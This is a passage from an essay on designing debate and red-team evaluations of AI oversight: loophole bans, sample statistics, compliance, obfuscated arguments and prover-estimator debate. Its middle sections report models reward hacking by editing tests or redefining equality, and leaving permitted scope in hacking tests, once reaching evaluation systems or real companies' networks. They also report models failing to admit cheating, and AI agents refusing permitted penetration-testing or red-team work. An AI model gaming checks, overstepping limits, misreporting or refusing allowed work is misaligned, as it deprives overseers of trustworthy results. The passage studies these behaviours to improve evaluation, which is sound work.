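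This measure corrects for how often models choose to lie, but not for how well they lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues accept that their experiments work only because current models act truthfully or untruthfully on request, and that they have to assume the models do so reasonably well. A model that lies badly would leave a search gap, and the ranking of two protocols could reverse once it learned to lie better.

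### When a ban improves the search

So far, the ban has only made danger harder to see. It can't raise the highest success rate possible, but it can raise the rate evaluators actually achieve. People who already have a good trick may stop looking for a better one, and banning that trick can make them look again.

Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect and have studied it in chess. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave 17 expert and 17 novice players a position with a familiar, fairly good move and a less familiar, better one. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move. Eye-tracking showed that those players kept looking at that move's part of the board throughout the trial. In other positions the familiar move was a blunder, and all the experts avoided it.

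Sheridan and Reingold also describe earlier experiments in which experts missed the quickest route to checkmate because they had found a slower, familiar one. The experts said they were looking for alternatives but kept looking at the same squares. Other experts found the quickest route when shown a version of the position without the familiar solution. This suggests that encouraging evaluators to try other ideas may not be enough.

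Software testers have a similar problem with "fuzzing", in which a program feeds another program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. Some bugs cause crashes so often that the fuzzer can't get past them to test the rest of the code. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) reports that 1,773 of 16,211 bugs, or 11%, blocked further testing. For some of these, developers can remove the check that causes the crash and carry on testing. Similarly, debate organisers can exclude a known trick so that they can test for other problems.

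But bugs that block testing are also easy to find. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* points out that if such a bug is a security flaw, an attacker may quickly come across it. Excluding the bug lets the testers learn about the rest of the program but makes their results less representative of what an attacker would do first.

Automated attackers also tend to repeat the same tricks. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two systems that learn to write prompt injections. Against a small model, one succeeded 69% of the time during training and the other 33%. They then trained the model separately on each system's attacks to make it more resistant. Training on the more successful system's attacks gave worse protection. The strongest of three new attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 27.5% against the model trained on the other system's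 attacks. They attribute this partly to a lack of variety, since an attacker that had found a trick that worked, such as claiming that the user's task was already complete, tended to repeat it.

Earlier designers tried to stop attackers from repeating the same trick by rewarding variety in the text, but the attackers could earn the reward by rephrasing it. He and colleagues instead reward a successful attack if it can't be explained as a combination of strategies already found. Organisers who write a ban for people should also define the forbidden tactic by how it works, because if they ban only particular wording, evaluators may spend their time rephrasing it.

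Another approach is to periodically retrain the target model to resist the attacks found so far. In *Active Attacks* (2025), this pushed the attacker towards strategies it had neglected.

These examples support a ban only indirectly. The chess researchers changed the position, and the *Active Attacks* researchers changed the model, so in both cases the familiar solution stopped working. Evaluators who obey a ban still know that the trick would work, and may keep thinking about it.

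If a ban does redirect the evaluators' effort, the effect could be large. Suppose a familiar trick that the ban rules out wins 30% of debates, and a permitted strategy that nobody has thought of wins 45%. An unrestrained team perfects the familiar trick and reports a 30% failure rate. A restrained team has to keep looking, finds the better strategy and reports 45%. The restriction gap is zero because the best strategy is permitted, and the ban has made the test more accurate by narrowing the search gap.

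### What thirty failed attempts show

Besides the two gaps, there is the ordinary uncertainty of a small sample. Suppose, again for illustration, that restrained evaluators make 30 independent attempts and all of them fail. The success rate might be zero, but the evaluators may also have been unlucky. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)^30. Setting this equal to 5% gives

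*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

If the true success rate were above 9.5%, 30 straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 9.5% the 95% upper limit. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 10% here. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or complications. By this rule, evaluators would need about 300 straight failures to bring the limit down to 1%.

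Some statisticians use a stricter version. Bland (2013), in *Detecting a single event*, sets the chance of seeing no events at 2.5%, as in an ordinary two-sided confidence interval, instead of 5%. For 30 attempts this raises the limit to about 11.6%, so organisers should state which version they used.

Whichever version they choose, the limit applies only to how often those evaluators succeed with the strategies they chose from the permitted set. It is not a limit on *W*(*R*), because more skilled evaluators might have found a better strategy. It also doesn't limit how often the banned trick would work. If a loophole would beat the judge 60% of the time, it would still do so after a thousand failed attempts to win without it.

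The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent. If three teams make ten attempts each, a team that misses the judge's weak point on its first attempt may well miss it on the other nine. In the extreme case, each team's attempts all turn out the same way, so the organisers have only three independent results and the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%.

### A randomised comparison

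The best way to measure the effect of a ban would be to randomly assign some evaluators to obey it and others to use any method that works. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Feffer and colleagues varied the instructions for AI attackers, but they took the rules of conduct from existing templates instead of varying them separately, and they had no human participants. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* reports that a lie-detection test became less accurate when some subjects were taught a way to beat it, which is closer to supplying a method than to banning one.

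The hacking experiment analysed by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues is a useful model, although it didn't ban anything. The researchers randomly assigned professional red-teamers to four groups, which differed in whether the network contained decoys and whether the instructions included the sentence "There may be deception on the network." The analysis covered 123 people, with 28 to 35 in each group. They worked alone on identical copies of the network, with dividers between their desks, a proctor in the room and instructions not to discuss the task.

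A debate version could work as follows:

1. The organisers describe the loophole in the same words to every team. Otherwise the ban itself would tell the restrained teams about a trick that the others might not know.
2. They randomly tell half the teams not to use it and the other half that they may.
3. Both groups get the same questions, time and pay, and pay depends on winning.
4. The judges and honest debaters don't know which group they are facing.
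5. The organisers record how each dishonest win happened, and count a debate that never ends according to a rule they set in advance.

The organisers should also run both groups over the same period. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), another hacking experiment, the control group took part in November and December 2024 and the comparison group in February and March 2025. Differences between such groups could partly reflect who signed up in each period.

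The organisers could test whether a ban makes judges less careful by telling a randomly chosen half of them which tactics are off limits. Combined with the first random choice, this would give four groups, like those in the decoy experiment.

The difference between the restrained and unrestrained teams would not be a pure measure of the restriction gap. It would equal

restriction gap + restrained teams' search gap − unrestrained teams' search gap.

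If the ban makes teams search better, the restrained teams have the smaller search gap, and the experiment understates the restriction gap. The result could even be negative, as in the illustration where the restrained team reported 45% and the unrestrained team 30%. Records of how each team won would help explain such a result.

How many attempts would this take? Suppose the organisers want to distinguish a 10% success rate under the ban from a 30% rate without it. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% "power"). These figures are again illustrative. The standard formula for the number of attempts in each group is

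*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*a* − *b*)²,

where *a* and *b* are the two success rates and *m* is their average. With *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.2, the answer is about 62 attempts per group, or 124 in total. Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect. Distinguishing 10% from 20% takes about 199 attempts per group.

The decoy experiment found a smaller difference. Thirteen of the roughly 60 people who faced no decoys stole valuable files, compared with six of the roughly 60 who faced decoys. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055), so it remains in doubt.

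The figure of 62 assumes that every attempt is independent, as it would be if each came from a different team. When a team makes several attempts, they share its skill and its favourite tricks, so each additional attempt provides less new information. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number by

1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*,

where *k* is the number of attempts per team and *r* measures how similar a team's results are, from 0 for no more alike than results from different teams to 1 for identical. With an illustrative *r* of 0.2, the organisers would need:

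| Attempts per team | Attempts per group | Teams per group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 62 | 62 |
| 5 | 112 | 23 |
| 10 | 174 | 18 |
| 50 | 670 | 14 |

However many attempts each team makes, the organisers can't manage with fewer than about 13 teams per group.

Judges can create the same problem, because they may recognise a trick they have seen before. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each participant evaluated only one debate, so that earlier debates couldn't influence later judgments.

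Analysts can also account for groups of related attempts after the experiment. Feffer and colleagues used a statistical model that gave each template, type of harm and target model its own baseline success rate, and organisers could do the same for each team. But such a model can't make up for a lack of independent evidence. Feffer and colleagues' 22,500 attacks all came from five instruction templates. Each template either always or never included examples, so, as they acknowledge, the apparent effect of examples may partly reflect other features of those templates. For the same reason, organisers with a fixed budget should usually recruit more teams instead of asking a few teams for more attempts.

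## Whether evaluators follow the instruction, and what else it changes

A randomised comparison of restrained and unrestrained teams relies on the restrained teams doing what the organisers ask. Some may use the banned tactic anyway. Others may read the ban more narrowly or broadly than the organisers meant, or avoid permitted tactics that look like the banned one, just to be safe. These departures distort the result in different ways.

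### Breaches, misreadings and excess caution

Suppose again that a banned trick wins 60% of debates and the best permitted strategy wins 10%. If the restrained teams secretly use the trick in a fifth of their debates, they will win 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% overall. The organisers will think permitted strategies work twice as well as they do. If the unrestrained teams always use the trick, the difference between the groups will be 40 percentage points instead of 50, so the ban will seem to matter less than it does.

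Organisers who know how often teams broke the ban can correct for this. The unrestrained teams used the trick in every debate and the restrained teams in 20%, a difference of 80 points. Dividing the 40-point difference in wins by 0.8 gives 50 points, the full effect of the trick. This assumes that the trick adds as much, on average, in the debates where teams broke the ban as in the others.

Discarding the debates with breaches could overstate how often permitted strategies win, because people are probably more likely to cheat when they expect to lose. Suppose permitted strategies win 20% of debates on the easier half of the questions and none on the harder half, and teams use the forbidden trick in 40% of debates on the harder half. Out of every 100 debates, the organisers would discard 20, all on hard questions. The permitted strategies would win 10 of the remaining 80, or 12.5%, compared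 with 10% if everyone had obeyed.

Evaluators will interpret a vague ban differently. Under OpenAI's replay rule, one debater might have considered a third replay abusive, while another might have asked for six and believed that was allowed. The overall success rate would then be an average over several different tests, and it could be too high or too low. Each team will also tend to stick to its own interpretation, which makes results within a team more alike, so the organisers need more teams.

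Excess caution can only make the protocol look safer. If *R*′ is the part of the permitted set *R* that evaluators are willing to use, then *W*(*R*′) ≤ *W*(*R*). For example, if organisers forbid debaters to invent expert credentials, a cautious debater may also stop quoting real experts out of context. The judge then gets credit for resisting an argument the debater never made. This loss counts as part of the search gap, but giving the debater more time won't reduce it, because the debater has already thought of the argument and rejected it.

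### What published exercises forbade

Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 were automated and 38 used people. They classify 20 of those 38 by whether the organisers limited the attackers' methods, listing 16 as unrestricted and four as restricted. The labels are loose, so these counts are only weak evidence that bans are rare.

At least three of the 16 "unrestricted" exercises restricted how people could attack. In an Anthropic study, the organisers told crowdworkers not to cover several topics in one conversation. In a Meta study, people tried to get a chatbot to use offensive language but had to avoid clearly offensive words themselves. The competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents also had specific rules of engagement, as Feffer and colleagues themselves record.

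The Meta rule could easily have made evaluators too cautious. Someone trying hard to follow it might have avoided the subject of racism altogether, even though a polite question about race could have drawn an offensive reply. Success rates alone can't show whether this happened.

Of the four exercises listed as restricted, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the one with the clearest ban. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. The organisers forbade destructive actions, such as deleting data or overloading a service, and confined the attack to 12 sections of the network. Participants who found a destructive attack were supposed to document that it was feasible without carrying it out. They had to ask permission before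 taking any action that seemed more likely to do harm than to provide value.

Careful testers could disagree about when to ask, but they had little reason to break the rules on purpose, because each received a flat $2,000 and the researchers recorded their screens. People competing for a prize without anyone watching might behave differently.

The scoring could also make a cautious tester look less skilled. Testers earned points for how hard a weakness was to find and to exploit, but those who only confirmed that it existed lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them. A weakness rated 4 for finding and 5 for exploiting was therefore worth 9 points to someone who exploited it and 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points to someone who stopped short. (Both also received points for the seriousness of the weakness.)

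Some of the AI agents were far more cautious than the organisers wanted. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4, refused the task and found nothing. One version of ARTEMIS, a system built by Lin and colleagues, gave most of the hands-on work to the same model. That version didn't refuse, found nine valid weaknesses and came second overall. Testing with only Claude Code would have produced no successful attacks on a network where the ten professionals found 49 weaknesses.

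In the other three exercises, the limits came mainly from the design:

- Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, entered 222 questions into four chatbots, with no further instructions or follow-up. Doctors rated the answers and found between 21.6% and 43.2% of them problematic, depending on the chatbot. The doctors weren't attacking anything, so they had nothing to hold back.

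- Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, mostly used an AI attacker to manipulate voice agents of the kind that banks and IT helpdesks use. It pursued five kinds of attack and had ten turns per conversation, after which the attempt counted as a failure. Human attackers were better than the AI at getting past identity checks, but not consistently better at the other attacks.

- Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, describe a study with nearly 800 participants on whether an Amazon model could help people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also tested the model's hacking skills on practice networks, which limited the targets without anyone having to name a forbidden one.

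Only Lin and colleagues clearly asked capable attackers not to use a method they could have used. Readers who took "restricted" to mean "told to hold back" would overestimate how much evidence there is about such requests.

### What else the wording changes

Even if everyone obeys a ban, adding it changes the instructions in other ways. They become longer, and the organisers may have to define the forbidden tactic or give an example. A simulation by Feffer and colleagues suggests that such changes can affect the results on their own.

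They started with five sets of instructions from real exercises, all written for people. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to physical safety and to mental health) and at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the most detailed one added instructions for making a particular poison.

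The same model then wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them automatically. The researchers tried every attack on five main target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts (45 sets × 100 attacks × 5 models). Some responses were unusable, which left 20,812 valid results. Another AI system scored each response from 1 to 10 for harmful compliance, and the researchers counted scores of 6 or more as successful attacks.

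| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named in more detail | 16.1% |
| Harm named with a specific example | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With sample topics or attacks | 21.7% |
| Without them | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without them | 18.7% |

Attacks from instructions with examples succeeded about 50% more often than attacks from instructions without them. Detail had a smaller effect, which depended on the type of harm. For autonomy, success fell from 19.2% with the broadest wording to 15.3% with the most detailed, and for physical harm it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% at the most detailed. On GLM-5.2, the largest target model, attacks from broad instructions about physical harm succeeded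 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% for the two more detailed versions, and naming a danger the model was well guarded against seems to have triggered refusals.

A ban might have similar side effects. For instance, adding two paragraphs to explain what counts as an unfair replay could turn short instructions into medium-length ones. If the debaters then did worse because of the extra text, the organisers might wrongly blame the loss of the tactic. They could check by giving the unrestrained teams an explanation of the same length that ends with permission instead of a ban.

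But the simulation can't show how large such effects would be in a debate, because its AI attackers may respond to wording differently from people. The main patterns remained when Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more advanced commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target. The model that wrote the first set of attacks refused the task when its reasoning was on, so the researchers ran it with reasoning off. This is another example of an AI evaluator avoiding work that the organisers allowed.

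The researchers varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, so the evidence about those is experimental. The evidence about length, examples and definitions is observational, because the researchers measured these after the rewriting. Long instructions, for example, had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once the analysis adjusted for other differences. By one common statistical measure, the instructions' properties explained only about 6% of the variation in the results. Adding the target model, the kind of harm and the original instructions raised this to about 10%.

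The rules of conduct in the original instructions may also have distorted one of these findings. Only two of the five originals defined the harm, and both also restricted the attackers' behaviour, so the lower success rate with definitions might partly reflect those restrictions. The simulation shows that instructions matter, but not what is lost by imposing a ban.

### AI systems told not to exploit a flaw

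Organisers increasingly use AI systems as attackers, so they need to know whether a model will obey a ban. The best evidence comes from tests of models' own abilities, where models sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests that check answers to programming tasks, so that the tests contradicted the written requirements. For instance, if the requirements implied that a function should return 4, an altered test might accept only 5. A model could pass only by violating the requirements, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

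ImpossibleBench tried four prompts on one set of tasks, all of which told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest also asked it to pass every test, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and not to tailor its code to pass it. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On a second set of tasks, which used larger programs with many files, a similar change only reduced the rate from 66% to 54%.

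In an earlier experiment, METR, which evaluates AI models, added different requests to a single programming task for OpenAI's o3 (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3 began by describing a plan to exploit the scoring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, reprints the rates in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

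| Model and task | Comparison prompt | Rate | Request or stricter prompt | Rate |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| GPT-5, first set | Looser wording | 92% | Strictest wording | 1% |
| o3, first set | Looser wording | Over 85% | Strictest wording | 33% |
| GPT-5, larger programs | Looser wording | 66% | Strict wording | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, larger programs | Looser wording | 55% | Strict wording | 50% |
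| o3, METR's task | No added request | 80% | "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| o3, METR's task | No added request | 80% | "Please do not reward hack" | 70% |
| o3, METR's task | No added request | 80% | Use only intended methods | 95% |

Only METR's rows compare runs with a request to runs without one. With 20 runs per version, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, and the apparent increase from 80% to 95% is three, so chance could explain both. Zhong and colleagues compared weaker and stronger versions of a ban. Some of the cheating under their loosest prompt may have come from its conflicting demands, since no model could follow the requirements and pass every test.

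When Claude models cheated on the larger programs, they mostly edited the tests, which plainly broke the ban. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some left the tests alone but changed what "equal" meant, so that any answer would count as correct. This obeyed the ban on editing tests but defeated its purpose, and organisers who counted only edited tests would have missed it.

A breach can also be an accident. One of METR's tasks allowed only a small set of programming operations, and models often used others. METR couldn't tell whether the models were trying to raise their scores or had forgotten the rule, so it left that task out of its count of reward hacking. The reason would matter less to the organiser of a debate, because forgetting a ban distorts the success rate as much as deliberately breaking it.

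People seem to obey more often than models, though the comparison is uneven because people had easier ways to cheat. METR pays human testers more for higher scores, yet it knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did. It had also occasionally caught people using easier methods that the models lacked, such as starting the clock late. METR suggests that people might behave more like the models if they had only the cleverer methods.

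Stronger models than GPT-5 and o3 still have this problem. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it analysed, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, sometimes broke the rules or left the permitted scope in hacking tests. More capable models were not consistently better or worse. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, the model tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. In September 2026, Anthropic described tests in which its models broke into real companies' systems after being told that everything was a simulation. They were able to do so because no technical barrier kept them inside the stated boundary.

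None of these models was assigned to defeat an overseer, so their behaviour doesn't show how often an AI debater would break a ban. But organisers can't assume that a model will obey a request just because it understands it. After o3 produced a plan to exploit the scoring, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time.

Technical limits were more reliable but had drawbacks. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests avoided most of that loss, although they could still write code that recognised a particular test. Letting a model stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger programs from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. A dishonest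 debater could similarly be allowed to report a banned winning move instead of having to choose between using it and losing.

### What organisers need to record

Readers can't judge compliance without the exact wording of the ban. Feffer and colleagues found that some researchers withhold their instructions to prevent misuse. Organisers should also keep any answers they gave to evaluators' questions. If a debater asks whether four replays are too many and the organiser says no, that answer becomes part of that debater's rule. If publishing the full text would be dangerous, organisers can still say which kinds of action they banned and whether they gave examples.

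Organisers should record each breach, including when it happened and whether the evaluator was losing at the time, and explain how they looked for breaches. METR compared two methods on the same set of runs by an older model. A search for suspiciously high scores found three cases of cheating, and an AI monitor found four. Only two cases appeared on both lists. If the methods were independent, a standard estimate of the true total would be 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6, one more than the five they found between them. The numbers are far too small for a precise estimate, but each method missed at least one case that the other found, so organisers should use more than one check.

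Evaluators who are too cautious don't break the instruction, so organisers have to ask them about ideas they abandoned. Evaluators could note each idea when they drop it and say whether they thought it was banned, weren't sure, or expected it to fail. The organisers could then tell them which ideas were allowed, or pass those ideas to another team to try. Notes made during the debate should be more reliable than memories afterwards, when evaluators know who won.

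Such notes are less trustworthy when the evaluator is an AI system. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempts either. Organisers therefore need complete records of what AI evaluators do, though even those won't reveal every strategy a model considered and dropped.

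Organisers should report what evaluators stood to gain by breaking the ban and what penalty, if any, they faced if caught. A debater who is paid a flat fee and whose screen is recorded has little reason to cheat. If a debater under the same ban were competing for a large prize with nobody watching, the same success rate would be much weaker evidence about the permitted strategies.

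## Whether the excluded loopholes are artefacts of the experiment or flaws in the protocol

A loophole is an artefact of the experiment if trained AI systems, in the roles that people played, either couldn't use it or would gain nothing from it. Otherwise it is a flaw in the protocol, and asking evaluators not to use it creates a restriction gap.

Organisers need to check whether an AI debater could exploit a loophole and whether it would have a reason to. A human debater paid by the hour has a reason to drag out a debate. An AI debater could drag it out just as easily, but it earns no wages, so it would learn to do this only if delay improved its score.

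### Four common loopholes

Stalling through endless replays was an artefact of the experiment, but AI debaters could also stall by returning to the same question, which is a flaw in the protocol. Barnes and Christiano therefore penalised debaters for choosing the subject.

Ambiguous wording is also partly a flaw in the protocol and partly an artefact of the experiment. A dishonest debater who switches between two meanings of "the iceberg" exploits a weakness that AI debaters could exploit too, which is the reason for cross-examination. But the physics questions were also sometimes ambiguous, and Barnes and Christiano regarded disputes about what a question meant as mostly an artefact. They appointed a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as the judge and explained the wording without seeing the debate or the correct answer.

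Trained AI debaters have since rediscovered this tactic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions in front of a weaker AI judge. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses one model's verdicts as the reward for training another.) The critic learned to complain about ambiguities in the problems, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. This rarely persuaded the judge but occasionally earned part of the reward, so the loophole wasn't purely an artefact of the experiment. The finished protocol could keep a question-definer to settle such complaints.

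Dishonest human debaters also sometimes misread their opponents on purpose. When Kenton and colleagues used an especially weak judge, the critic routinely invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and easily swayed the judge. With the stronger judge, the critic mostly pointed out steps the solver had skipped or quibbled about wording. AI debaters can therefore misread deliberately, but how well this works depends on the judge. Software could catch the invented quotations, but only a judge who rereads the problem can reject a false claim that the solver misread it.

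Judges' inattention looks like the clearest artefact of the four. Barnes and Christiano found that some of the online workers they hired as judges weren't paying attention, so they added a screening test. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which showed that they were careful but not experts.

Judging can become careless even when the judge is an AI that doesn't get bored. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge received no training, so the change must have come from what the solver had learned to write. Organisers would miss this problem if they only replaced careless human judges with attentive ones.

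### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

By late 2020, the OpenAI team had rules to deal with evasion, ambiguity and stalling, but dishonest debaters could still use what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. These have a great many steps, of which one or a few are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and when the judge checks a step, it is almost always right.

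Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. They assume that neither debater can find those primes. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and makes two claims:

1. There is no such factor below *X*.
2. There is no such factor above *X*.

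At least one claim must be false, and the dishonest debater chooses *X* so that the two seem equally doubtful. The honest debater knows that factors exist, because a standard test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But the test doesn't reveal which claim to attack. Anyone who could always tell could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor.

The honest debater's argument also has two parts, that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right. The dishonest debater can reply that one of these must be wrong, without knowing which, and each side is then making the same complaint about the other.

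Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors, so a mistake in the proof would have been found. The physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied, and the judge could not tell it from an honest one.

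### How to hide one false step among a thousand

A version from formal logic shows how small the chance of finding the flaw can become. The statement "*A* ⇒ *F*" means "if *A*, then *F*", and is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a statement *A* that, as far as either debater knows, has a 50% chance of being true.
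2. Assert both *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*, which together imply *F*. Exactly one of them is false, but nobody knows which.
3. Choose another such statement, *B*, and support *A* by asserting *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*.
4. Choose a third, *C*, and support *A* ⇒ *F* in the same way, by asserting *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) and (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*).

There are now four supporting statements, and only one of them is false:

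| If *A* is | and | the false statement is |
|---|---|---|
| false | *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| false | *B* is false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| true | *C* is true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| true | *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

Each row has a 25% chance of being the real one. The debater can split every statement again, and after *d* rounds there are 2^*d* statements, one of which is false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 statements. A judge who checks ten of them at random has just under a 1% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 512 for an even chance.

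A dishonest debater can do something similar in ordinary language rather than formal logic. They pick a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. If the sub-claim is false and the honest debater doesn't challenge it, the dishonest debater gains a false premise to argue from, and after enough repetitions can defend almost anything.

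### Why a ban would have hidden the fault

Obfuscated arguments are a flaw in the protocol. An AI debater could write long arguments far more quickly than a person, and would benefit whenever its opponent couldn't find the flawed step. If the organisers had asked dishonest debaters to avoid such arguments, judges would presumably have reached the correct verdict more often, and the organisers might have concluded that their rules worked.

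The team would also have missed a limit on what debate can verify. The original theorems assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the debaters' power is limited, judges can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are claims with a written proof short enough to be read by a fast checker that can make some random choices, so the debaters might as well write out the whole proof.

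The ban would also have been hard to define. A rule against long arguments in which every step matters would have excluded many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano give two honest arguments about physics that each had around 30 steps when less than half written. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

The organisers also could not have required debaters to give their real reasons, because an expert may know the answer through intuition built up over hundreds of problems and then have to construct a different argument that a layperson can follow. A rule against defending conclusions that debaters know to be false would be clear, but it would eliminate the dishonest side of the debate.

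### Winning without finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the bad step. The two AI systems have different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or correct.
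4. That subclaim becomes the subject of the next round.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the judge checks in each round whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its earlier one. If they are inconsistent in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains *r*^*k* points in round *k*. If the prediction fails, the prover loses the same amount. A prover that called the estimate correct scores nothing. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. The estimator's total is always the negative of the prover's. Because *r* is greater than 2, each round is worth more than all the earlier ones combined.

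In the factoring example, the estimator could give the first claim a 50% chance and the second no chance if the first is true. To profit, the prover would have to determine whether there is a factor below *X*. It can't, so its guesses are no better than chance and it earns about zero on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can always find probabilities that a dishonest prover can't reliably beat, and that the estimator doesn't need much more computing power than the prover to do so.

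But a dishonest estimator can do the same to an honest prover. Suppose an honest argument has 100 steps, all true and all necessary, and the estimator gives each one an independent 99% chance of being true. The implied probability of the conclusion is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The prover knows the estimator is wrong, but each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the prover may have no large error to point to.

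Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. Independent evidence can make an argument stable. If five independent experiments each have a 90% chance of being right, and the conclusion needs only three of them, its chance of being true is about 99%. An honest prover with only unstable arguments will lose. They consider this an error on the safe side, because the judge rejects a truth instead of accepting a falsehood. (Their July 2026 revision corrects a mistake in the main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability.)

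In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but objected that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had asked how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones that look the same, and rejecting both doesn't answer that. As she understood it, the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed and added that later experiments had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem.

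Barnes's objection seems right, and it affects how organisers should test the new protocol. If they assign only dishonest provers, they will test only the side that already has a proof. They also need dishonest estimators, who try to defeat true claims by doubting every step a little.

Some failures in such a test would still be artefacts of the experiment. Irving explained that the protocol assumes two similar systems with the same knowledge. If a physicist played the prover and a novice played the estimator, the physicist might win with a flaw that only a physicist would notice. Using two copies of the same model would avoid that problem.

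In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) were the first to try training AI systems on this protocol, using questions about long stories and models with between one and eight billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. They blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. But the provers often couldn't break a claim into relevant subclaims, and the researchers trained the estimator on another model's verdicts instead of its own score in the game. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, so the experiment is better evidence about small models than about whether the protocol works.

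### What debaters learn when winning is rewarded

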